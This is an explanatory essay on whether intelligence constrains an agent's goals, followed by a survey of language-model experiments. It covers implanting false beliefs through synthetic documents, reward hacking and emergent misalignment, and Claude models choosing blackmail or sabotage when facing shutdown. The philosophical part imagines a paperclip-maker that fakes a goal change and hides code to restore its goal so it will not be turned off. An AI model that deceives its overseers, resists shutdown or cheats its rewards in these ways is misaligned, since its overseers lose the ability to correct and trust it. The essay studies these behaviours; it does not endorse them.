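An agent devoted to a god loses the object of its goal if it learns that the god doesn't exist. Other goals may be hard to keep even if everything they refer to exists, because they conflict with reasoning or acting well. Some philosophers argue that every agent has certain aims just because it acts. If they are right, a paperclip-maker has an aim besides making paperclips, which might restrain it.

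### Aims that come with acting

Someone who moves chess pieces legally but doesn't care about checkmate isn't really playing chess. Constitutivism, as Katsafanas (2018) explains in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, applies the same idea to action in general. It holds that everything we do intentionally has some aim or follows some principle simply because it is an action, and that this gives every agent the same reasons, whatever else it wants.

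Velleman, who held that a belief is a state regulated for truth, makes a parallel claim about action in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (1996). He imagines that a child knocks a glass off a table and your hand shoots out to catch it before you realise. Later, an older child picks up a glass and calls "Here, catch!", and you catch it on purpose. Both movements have the same goal, so having a goal can't be what makes the second catch a full action. Velleman thinks the difference is that the second time you accept that you are going to catch the glass, and you move partly to make this true. He concludes that all full actions share the aim of conscious control over what one is doing.

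Elsewhere Velleman describes this aim as self-understanding. Katsafanas reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

1. People who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to watch themselves.
2. The best explanation is that they want to know what they are doing, and satisfy this desire by forming expectations about their actions and then fulfilling them.
3. This desire therefore helps to cause every action, so every action aims at self-understanding.
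4. Aims give agents reasons, so every agent has a reason to do what it would understand.

If you want coffee, it makes sense to walk to the kitchen and pour a cup, but not to pour the whole pot down the sink.

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard argues that we have practical reasons, not metaphysical ones, to regard ourselves as the same agent over time. In later work she argues that a movement counts as my action only if it comes from me as a whole. If I want both to go for a walk and to keep working, I need a principle for choosing between them. "Do whatever I want most" unites me to some degree, but Korsgaard thinks only Kant's categorical imperative does so fully. This is the principle that we should act only on rules we could will everyone to follow. If Korsgaard is right, anyone who acts is committed to it.

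Part of Korsgaard's argument is meant to show that we can't choose for one case alone, without a general principle. Garnett (2011), in *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, questions this step. Even if every choice does need a general principle, "make as many paperclips as possible" is one, and a machine that always followed it would have no conflicting desires to unite. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, mentions that Allan Gibbard made a similar objection to Korsgaard, using a coherent Caligula like Street's.

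### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch objects to every argument of this kind. He imagines a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim supposedly comes with agency. If we tell it that it isn't really acting, it can reply that it is happy to "shmact" instead. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) illustrates the objection with someone playing chess in a building about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct move, but the player should get out of the building. The aim of chess gives us reasons only if we have a reason to play, and Enoch thinks the aim of agency likewise gives us reasons only if we have a reason to be agents.

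Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that we can't stop being agents to consider whether agency is worthwhile, the way we can stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth playing, because weighing reasons is something agents do. Someone who takes a sleeping pill gives up agency for the night, but is still an agent when deciding to take it. A shmagent that argued with us about its reasons would therefore already be an agent.

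Silverstein agrees that there is something wrong with Enoch's challenge but thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word, since we escape agency every time we fall asleep. Having to use agency to leave it doesn't make it inescapable, just as having to do something in your office before you leave doesn't make the office a prison. He thinks an agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, and under the norms of action it sometimes shouldn't, as when a patient chooses a general anaesthetic. But a being that isn't an agent can't ask for reasons, because it doesn't engage in practical reasoning. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* adds that agency could give agents reasons even if nothing had a reason to be an agent.

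These replies may be enough to answer a sceptic, but they are less useful for predicting what a capable machine will want, because a shmagent doesn't have to argue with anyone. Ferrero accepts that some beings could be wholly indifferent to agency. If the definition of an agent includes an aim at self-understanding, a designer might leave that aim out and still build a machine that predicts prices and runs a factory. We would have to deny that the machine was really acting, but it would still use up resources such as wire.

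Leaving the aim out might make the machine less capable, since a planner that couldn't predict its own next move would plan badly. If every capable machine must have the aim, how much this restricts the machine's other goals depends on the version of constitutivism. On the least ambitious version that Katsafanas describes, acting commits an agent only to taking the necessary means to its ends. Street thinks valuing anything also commits us to making our values coherent, but to nothing more. Velleman thinks the aim of self-understanding favours morality without requiring it. Korsgaard thinks the core of modern morality follows from the nature of action.

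A paperclip-maker easily satisfies the first two views. It also understands itself better than most people do, because a single goal explains everything it does. If it started sparing villages for no reason connected with paperclips, it would understand itself less. According to a review of Velleman's *How We Get Along*, he connects self-understanding with morality through other people, because it is easier to make sense of oneself when cooperating honestly with them. But other people could fully understand a paperclip-maker and still want it to stop.

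Only Korsgaard's view would clearly restrain the machine, and it requires a much richer account of action. Katsafanas compares such accounts to defining driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws. Every driver would then have a reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition includes the laws.

### Goals that work against intelligence

Some goals conflict with intelligence. Armstrong's examples are wanting to be much less efficient and wanting to impress people who want you to be so. An intelligent agent with either goal would probably achieve it and then no longer be intelligent. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent. But a machine that wanted to become stupid in a hundred years could be highly intelligent until then.

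Armstrong also imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A reasoner's Gödel statement is a true statement that, by Gödel's theorem, the reasoner cannot prove. Becoming more intelligent doesn't bring the agent any closer to its goal, because the goal then refers to a version that is more intelligent still.

An agent can keep a goal it can never achieve. Armstrong points out that an intelligent agent could try to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It would soon realise that this meant proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. The goal is probably hopeless, but pursuing it doesn't make the agent worse at reasoning.

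### The price of a protected belief

The machine whose only goal is to remain certain that it will never rain has to choose between that goal and the evidence. Other agents might protect a belief as one goal among several. Suppose a paperclip-maker also wants to keep believing that its oldest supplier is honest. Its credence is 0.99, but the evidence supports only 0.3. It regularly makes what amount to even-odds bets on this belief, gaining one unit if the supplier is honest and losing one if not.

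The machine expects to gain 0.99 – 0.01 = 0.98 from each decision, but the evidence implies an average result of 0.3 – 0.7 = –0.4. A machine with a credence of 0.3 would bet the other way and gain 0.4 on average.

| Decisions that turn on the claim | What the machine expects | Average result | Average result with a credence of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | –0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 9.8 | –4 | 4 |
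| 100 | 98 | –40 | 40 |

These figures are averages over two possible outcomes, because all the decisions depend on the same claim and so succeed or fail together. After 100 decisions, there is a 30 per cent chance that the machine is 100 units ahead and a 70 per cent chance that it is 100 behind. If no decision depended on the claim, the machine would lose nothing by believing it. For example, a machine could be certain that the number of stars is even and still run a factory very well.

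Protecting one belief can also damage others. Suppose the credence of 0.99 was reasonable until three independent audits came back, each with a result about six times as likely if the supplier was dishonest. Together they should have reduced the credence to about 0.3. To stay at 0.99, the machine has to treat all three audits as worthless. If it stops trusting audits in general, other suppliers can cheat it too. It could limit the damage by ignoring only audits of this supplier, but it would need to recognise which evidence to ignore, including indirect evidence about the supplier.

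The machine also can't see how much its belief makes it lose, because it expects to win every bet. An agent that reasons well now and plans to change its beliefs later can estimate the loss in advance. Suppose it has a credence of 0.3 today and could edit its memory tomorrow to raise this permanently to 0.99. If it has 100 of these decisions to make, the edit would turn an expected total gain of 40 into an expected total loss of 40, a difference of 80. If certainty is worth 50 to the agent, it should leave its memory alone. With only 20 decisions to make, the difference would be 16, and it should make the edit. The agent could also avoid the loss by first handing the decisions to someone else.

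This agent violates no norm of evidence today, since it correctly predicts that it will be overconfident tomorrow. Once it edits its memory, it no longer reasons well about the supplier. A good reasoner can therefore want to be certain of something regardless of the evidence, but it usually can't achieve that certainty and remain a good reasoner.

Some goals about one's own beliefs avoid this problem. Someone who wants to be certain that the door is locked can lock it and check. On Velleman's account, expecting to catch the glass even helps you catch it. The conflict arises when an agent wants to hold a belief whatever the facts are and can't change the facts to fit it.

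### When an agent would rewrite its goal

The paperclip-maker's refusal to collect stamps showed that it won't give up its goal without a good reason, just as it won't give up intelligence or accuracy without one. Bostrom calls this protection of present goals "goal-content integrity" and expects it of agents with almost any final goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes exceptions. In most of them, the agent expects that changing its goal will serve its present one, because other agents will notice the change and treat it differently.

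In the main example, a paperclip-making agent's programmers are likely to turn it off. It could promise to care about their welfare, but they know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Suppose it would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if left running with its old goal and 500 tonnes with the new one. If the probability that the programmers leave it running is 0.1 with the old goal and 0.9 with the new one, it can expect to make 100 tonnes if it keeps the old goal and 450 if it switches.

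The machine could expect 900 tonnes if it only pretended to change its goal and the programmers were just as likely to believe it. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. A machine might respond by making its code easier to read. It might also hide a program that would later restore its old goal. Its new self would then have a reason to find and remove that program.

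Threats can have a similar effect. A machine that rewrites itself to hate giving in to blackmail is a poor target if blackmailers know about the change. A paperclip-maker that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips.

Changes to an agent's goal can each look sensible and still add up to a disaster. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker form an alliance, and both adopt the goal of making paperclips and thumbtacks, valuing the two equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their new standard the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip-maker now opposes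 paperclips, even though each change was an improvement by the goal it held at the time. It could have prevented this by making its first change conditional on never accepting a later one that was worse by its original goal.

In the most extreme case, many machines with the same technology compete for scarce resources, even a small disadvantage is fatal, and they can't agree to limit the competition. Miller and colleagues argue that the survivors would give up nearly all their original goals in favour of whatever best influenced their rivals, and might end up with almost the same goal. They would be converging on what helps a machine survive, which need not be moral.

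They describe these cases as counterexamples to a strong orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. The cases don't refute the weaker thesis that each combination is possible in *some* environment. They also limit the independence claim, since a capable agent among powerful rivals may not keep its goal. But the pressure comes from the rivals rather than from the norms of good reasoning. A machine far more powerful than anyone else could reason just as well without needing to bargain.

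### Coherence and symmetry

Taylor argues that even without such rivals, intelligence changes an agent's values by making them more coherent. Simple agents can't do the calculations that decision theory requires, so their beliefs and preferences are inconsistent. Inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one they prefer. Starting with tea, they will swap it for cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, and be threepence poorer. Taylor concludes that inconsistent values don't combine easily with high intelligence, which counts against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and perhaps the weak form too.

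This is a good reason to expect capable agents to have fairly consistent goals, but we can infer little from it about which goals those will be. The drinker can remove the inconsistency by reversing any one of the three preferences, and their favourite drink will then be tea, coffee or cocoa depending on which one they reverse. Two people who started with the same inconsistent tastes could become equally coherent and want different things. This is compatible with Taylor's obliqueness thesis.

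Taylor also argues that intelligent agents notice more symmetries between the things they value, and adjust their values to match. For example, someone who would help a neighbour but not a stranger abroad might decide that distance makes no difference. Taylor observes that people who have thought hard about such questions are more likely to accept surprising conclusions like this one. This is weak evidence about minds in general, because they all started with human values, and people who like arguments from symmetry are probably more willing to keep thinking about them.

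Noticing that two things are alike doesn't change an agent's values unless the agent already has a view about which differences matter. A paperclip-maker will value a paperclip in Lagos as much as one in Paris, because both count toward its goal. It may notice that people have goals, as it does, but this similarity doesn't affect the number of paperclips.

### Petersen's route to ethics

Petersen accepts that a coherent Caligula may be possible but thinks that coherence could still make a superintelligence ethical, because of how it would have to acquire its goal. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have used the clip. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine must learn what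 its final goal is.

Petersen recognizes that, on Hume's view, it seems impossible for a machine to correct its own goal by reasoning. If it uses some standard to correct the goal, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. He replies that the standard can be coherence, which is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. Scrooge, for example, comes to value good cheer more than money. Although we could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, his idea of happiness was so vague that in working out what it involved, he was also working out what he wanted.

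Uncertainty about a goal might restrain a machine. Suppose it has a credence of 0.7 that only usable paperclips count toward its goal and 0.3 that all paperclips do. It can make 100 usable ones, or use up everybody and everything to make 200 that nobody will use. The first option is worth 100 on either view. The second is worth 0 on one view and 200 on the other, for an expected value of 60, so the machine chooses the first and leaves us alone. If its credence that all paperclips count rose above 0.5, it would choose the second. Its choice therefore depends heavily on what it treats as evidence about its goal, and Petersen admits that we don't know how to specify this.

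Petersen next argues that to be coherent over time, an agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Hortense, Street's version of the person who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, might have to hire thugs to drag her to the painful operation she had booked for a Tuesday. Petersen thinks she is more like someone who changes her goal twice a week than one agent with an odd goal.

Software that can copy itself and exchange memories has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants. Petersen takes up Bostrom's suggestion that we might distinguish such agents by "teleological threads", which follow a goal through whatever bodies or programs pursue it. The paperclip-maker will see its successors as part of its thread, and should see its human designers as part of it too. It can work out that they wanted paperclips for holding paper. Even a designer who built it for revenge belongs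 to other threads, with no clear boundary between her goals and everyone else's. The machine must then make all these goals cohere, and Petersen thinks this reasoning is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

The argument is most convincing for vague goals, because a machine that has to interpret its instructions may have good reason to ask what its designers meant. The step from knowing their goals to sharing them is much weaker. A woman may know that her parents had children so that someone would run the farm, and still become a dentist. She isn't incoherent, because her parents' plans are facts about them and not goals of hers. Petersen could reply that, while the machine is still working out its goal, nothing determines whose goals count as its own. But coherence alone wouldn't require it to include everyone's, since it could reach a coherent goal by leaving most of them out.

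Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because his argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. He also allows for an important exception. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing to learn about its final goal, and the argument wouldn't apply.

### What the paperclip-maker escapes

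Taylor's arguments don't work against a machine with such a specification either. "More paperclips are better" is consistent, and the machine already treats all paperclips alike. It needs accurate beliefs, but none of them has to be about whether paperclips are worth making. Categorical moral reasons might still count against its goal, but coherence alone wouldn't make it respond to them.

Armstrong distinguishes two ways orthogonality could fail for machines that people design. On the incompleteness view, no superintelligence we design could have certain goals. On the convergence view, all the superintelligences we design would end up with one of a few goals. The conflicts between goals and reasoning support something like incompleteness, but offer little support for convergence. As Armstrong points out, convergence would have to happen even if the designers knew about it and did everything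 they could to prevent it. He also asks why failed attempts to build in a goal should be expected to produce a narrow range of goals rather than a wide one.

The table sorts the goals by what happens to them in an agent that remains a good reasoner.

| Goal | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Being much less intelligent now | Excluded | Achieving it removes the intelligence |
| Being certain of a claim now, whatever the evidence | Excluded | The agent must ignore evidence |
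| Becoming certain of a claim later, whatever the evidence | Costly | The agent reasons well only until it succeeds, and then makes worse decisions |
| Preferences that run in a circle | Costly | The agent may pay to end up where it started |
| A goal that powerful rivals fear | Costly | The agent may do better by trading part of it away |
| A vague goal | Kept, but only after interpretation | Coherence allows more than one interpretation |
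| An exact, consistent goal about things that exist, such as making paperclips | Untouched | Accurate beliefs help the agent achieve it |

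## What experiments on language models show about beliefs and values

Language models acquire any goals they have through training, whereas philosophers can give an imaginary paperclip-maker an exact goal. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and its developers then train it further to be helpful and behave well. Both kinds of training adjust the same billions of numbers, which developers don't divide into some for beliefs and others for goals. Training meant to change a model's beliefs might therefore change its goals, or the reverse, and researchers can test whether this happens.

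### What would count as a belief or a goal

To find out what a person believes, we can ask them or offer them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that these methods don't suit language models, which can't collect their winnings and may not care about money. They recommend looking inside the model. As it processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a probe, a small separate program, to tell from the activations alone whether the sentence is true. If the probe succeeds, it may have found a state that the model uses to mark sentences as true. Herrmann and Levinstein think such a state is more like a belief the better it meets four standards:

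- *Accuracy:* on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the state mostly marks true sentences as true.
- *Coherence:* the state respects logic and doesn't change when we rephrase a sentence.
- *Uniformity:* the same state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use:* the model relies on the state to work out what to write.

Accuracy alone isn't enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had scored over 80 per cent on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had found something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might be nearly as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

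Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. A researcher can alter the model's activations so that they mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the original activations as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein's list includes accuracy but not good reasoning. They grant that philosophers might prefer to ask whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, since misleading text could leave a good reasoner with false beliefs. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models succeed. They also point out that true beliefs are as useful to a model whose goal is to deceive people as to one whose goal is to inform them. We can therefore look for a model's beliefs without first identifying its goals, as the distinctness claim would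 lead us to expect.

Goals have no equivalent of the accuracy test. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a way of acting. In one simulated town, each agent had a file of sentences describing its observations, plans and aims. One agent's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited everyone and asked what activities they would like. Many philosophers think that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on this view, the agent desired the party.

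An ordinary chatbot has no such file, so researchers observe how it behaves in many situations. They can't determine its goals from these observations alone. In the experiments below, a model's "values" are consistent tendencies in its behavior, which may or may not come from final goals.

### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models believe false things. Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false fact, another AI system wrote tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and academic papers, as if the fact were true. The researchers then trained the model on 40,000 of these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some were plausible pieces of news, while others contradicted basic science.

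One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when they actually use 350°F. A model that believed this would not only repeat it but also set a smart oven to the wrong temperature and allow for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents generally used the implanted facts in tasks like these. They also kept most of the false facts when the researchers warned them that their training had included something false, and when another model argued against the facts over four turns. Models that had only read a persuasive prompt also used the false facts, but often abandoned them when challenged.

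The least plausible implanted facts were more fragile. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could tell it was false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge, and it detected all but the most plausible falsehoods. As they note, a detectable difference need not indicate disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected a trace of that surprise.

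Implanting a fact can also affect beliefs about unrelated things. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured how well models could tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. Models with a single implanted fact became worse at this, although their scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

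Sutradhar and Roger's own method did less damage. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact in a special tag before its document so that the model would learn to believe whatever the tag contained. They then gave it new tagged facts and asked simple questions about them. The original model treated the fact as its own knowledge in 9 per cent of answers. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The training changes something closer to an epistemic norm than a single belief, since the model learns to trust one source without question.

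### A belief about cheating

Those two studies implanted beliefs about facts, so they don't show whether a new belief can change a model's values. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, came closer to testing this by implanting a belief about reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating. For example, a model asked to write a program might make it stop before any of the tests run. Models that learn to cheat can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Earlier researchers had found that the bad behaviour mostly doesn't spread if the prompt during training describes cheating as acceptable. Jose and Stastny asked whether implanting the belief that cheating is acceptable before training would work as well.

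Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix faults. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating. They measured its subsequent misconduct with a broad automated audit and two scenarios, one tempting it to blackmail someone and the other to frame a colleague.

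The documents increased misalignment. Overall misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four training runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. If the documents had made no difference, all four runs with them would score higher than all five without them by chance about once in 126 times. By contrast, describing cheating as acceptable in the training prompt kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

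The implanted belief may have been shallow, despite passing the tests. Or the model may really have believed that cheating was acceptable but kept an older association between cheating and bad character. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened this association. They also trained a model on documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical stances that had no earlier connection to it. After learning to cheat, that model adopted those stances.

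A belief can therefore influence the values a model learns, but the influence is hard to predict when the belief conflicts with something the model learned earlier. The result also shows that the tests of belief are incomplete, because the model used its new belief to answer questions and judge examples, but the belief did not guide what the model learned from its own behavior.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

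Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow kind of training to unrelated tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without telling them. On a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, the model gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, for example by saying that AIs should enslave humans. The effect almost disappeared when the examples were changed so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same.

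The contrast suggests that the model learned from what the code implied about the assistant, since secretly harming a user is evidence of bad character in a way that helping a teacher isn't. If so, the model formed something like a belief about the character it was playing and its conduct changed to match, which means its values changed by a process similar to inference.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation. They studied 12 combinations of models and harmful training sets, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from the average for the training examples. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the model's answer tended to be after training. The average correlation was –0.73, where –1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.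 This figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the layer of each network with the strongest correlation, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

The researchers also changed the format of the training examples while keeping their content. They put the bad medical advice into computer code and the insecure code into answers to requests for advice. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. If the models had simply inferred that they were playing a villain, the format should have mattered much less.

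Other researchers had found what looked like a single direction in the activations that corresponded to misalignment, whichever harmful data a model had learned from. Li and colleagues confirmed that the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about zero (–0.04). When they tried to correct a model trained on bad medical advice by removing the direction found for insecure code, its misalignment increased.

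These results count against a single switch between good and evil values, at least in the models tested. A model could still form a belief about its character that applies more strongly in some settings than in others. Whichever explanation is right, training on one kind of conduct also changed other kinds, so the developers could not adjust one value without changing others.

### Reasons and examples

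Training can also spread good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, Claude learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22 per cent of cases across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

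The obvious remedy, training the model on similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing, helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons. In the most efficient training set, the user rather than the assistant faced a hard choice, and the assistant gave careful advice. The table gives the size of each training set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

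| Added training | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The quality of the advice also mattered. An AI model had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Without this revision, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent. The revision may have improved more than the reasons in the answers, so we can't attribute the whole difference to better reasons. But the model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test had improved test scores without reducing misalignment in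 separate audits.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The experimental models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. Learning facts about a character therefore seems to have changed how the models behaved. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so a model can apparently know what Claude is supposed to value without fully sharing those values.

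Documents improved conduct here but made it worse in Jose and Stastny's experiment. One possible reason is that the constitution describes a decent character in familiar terms, while documents praising cheating contradict most of the text a model was trained on. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and don't claim the methods would prevent reward hacking.

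Success of this kind may also be unusual. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a model is honest in conversation but deceptive when it is running a business, then by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity we might describe it as having several local habits instead of one value.

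### Does capability bring good epistemic norms?

Greater capability may not make models better at judging evidence. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts took hold more firmly in larger models. They also tried different ways of getting a model that reasons step by step to examine its false beliefs critically at greater length, up to about 1,200 tokens, but none consistently weakened the beliefs. In one case, the model mentioned that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F and still concluded that 450°F was best.

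This shows that thinking for longer won't correct a mistake if all the thinking starts from the same false information. It doesn't show that the models were bad at judging evidence, because a person who had read 40,000 documents about baking cakes at 450°F, and had no oven to check them against, might reasonably believe them too.

A capable model might also report its evidence badly. Suppose it runs an experiment competently, gets a weak result and writes a summary that overstates it. We can't tell from the summary alone whether the model misjudged the evidence or judged it correctly and wrote what had earned approval in training. A model's internal states can differ from what it writes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system to translate activations into ordinary language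 and found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes such differences harder to detect from the text.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) argues that having a model check its own work and withdraw any conclusion that fails the check can make the model worse. This is a common proposal for improving a model's beliefs. Epistemic akrasia means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it. In Agolli's example, an AI agent correctly works out that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't find a particular mistake. The part of the agent that assesses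 its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that the flaw exists.

Most of us would say the agent should give up the belief, because it seems unable to tell good warnings from misleading ones and most are right. Agolli replies that the process that selects which conclusions to keep may use information that isn't available to the self-assessment.

Suppose the agent's self-assessment rejects 100 conclusions, of which 70 are mistaken and 30 are sound. Using its extra information, the agent drops 60 of the mistaken ones and keeps 27 of the sound ones. It is then akratic about 37 conclusions, made up of those 27 and the 10 remaining mistakes. Although 70 per cent of the rejected conclusions were mistaken, 73 per cent of the ones the agent kept are sound. A rule forcing the agent to follow its self-assessment would remove the 10 mistakes but also the 27 sound conclusions.

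Rewarding the agent for agreeing with itself is no safer, because it could learn to approve of whatever it already believes. Agolli recommends treating a negative assessment as a reason to check further or delay acting, but not as a veto. This is sensible for an agent that has the extra information, but another agent might keep the same conclusions only because it resists changing them. To tell these agents apart, we need to test them on cases where their beliefs and self-assessments disagree.

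An agent like Agolli's can follow a good norm without endorsing it. As agents become more capable, they probably acquire good epistemic norms mainly where training penalises mistakes. For example, a program that doesn't run fails its test, but an exaggerated summary may go unpenalised because it pleases the reader.

### Standards of belief in developers' documents

Developers specify good epistemic norms for their models rather than relying on capability alone to supply them. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lists truth-seeking among the values the company hopes Claude will have. This includes following the evidence and examining convenient conclusions at least as critically as inconvenient ones. Anthropic also asks Claude to be calibrated, so that its confidence matches how likely it is to be right.

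OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier edition, from February 2025, said they should express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and be more careful when the stakes are high. It ranked a confident wrong answer below no answer. These standards mainly cover a model's *statements*. They resemble Rudner's view that how much evidence we need depends on how bad a mistake would be.

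The documents set out what developers want from training, and the same training can teach a model to weigh evidence and to be polite, so listing calibration beside kindness doesn't make them the same kind of thing. The constitution connects the two on the grounds that acting well depends on seeing the situation accurately. Kornblith could say the same of acting badly, since a blackmailer also needs to know whether the engineer is having an affair.

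Kutasov and colleagues also mixed epistemic norms with values in their experiments. To produce examples with better ethical reasoning, they gave the model temporary instructions while it wrote them. The most effective instructions were to acknowledge uncertainty about the right course of action, oppose deception and respect established rules. Because the model received these instructions together, we can't tell how much the epistemic part contributed.

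### Other ways to build an agent

Training that aims to change a present language model's beliefs often changes its values too, and vice versa. But all these models learned from text that people wrote, in which opinions, motives and conduct tend to go together. For example, someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's software probably has other faults. A model trained to predict such text will learn this pattern, whether or not it holds for every possible mind.

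To show that beliefs and goals must be entangled in any capable agent, we would need an argument that covers designs other than language models, including machines that store their goals separately. A single capable agent whose goal we could replace without disturbing its beliefs would be a counterexample.

The language agents in the simulated town partly separate beliefs from goals. A designer could replace the sentence about holding a party with one about preventing parties and leave the agent's memories unchanged. But the agent's actions also depend on the underlying language model's own values, which that edit may not change. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, the prompt gave Claude the goal of serving American interests. After training on advice, the model refused to use blackmail for that purpose.

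The experiments give some support to the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, at the levels of capability they cover. Jose and Stastny's reward hackers all started from the same model and learned to cheat on nearly every problem, but they differed widely in how they behaved elsewhere. The experiments are less informative about whether a goal would remain stable, because in each case researchers changed the model's values from outside by training it. A model that learned new facts and reflected on its own values might change them in other ways, or keep them.
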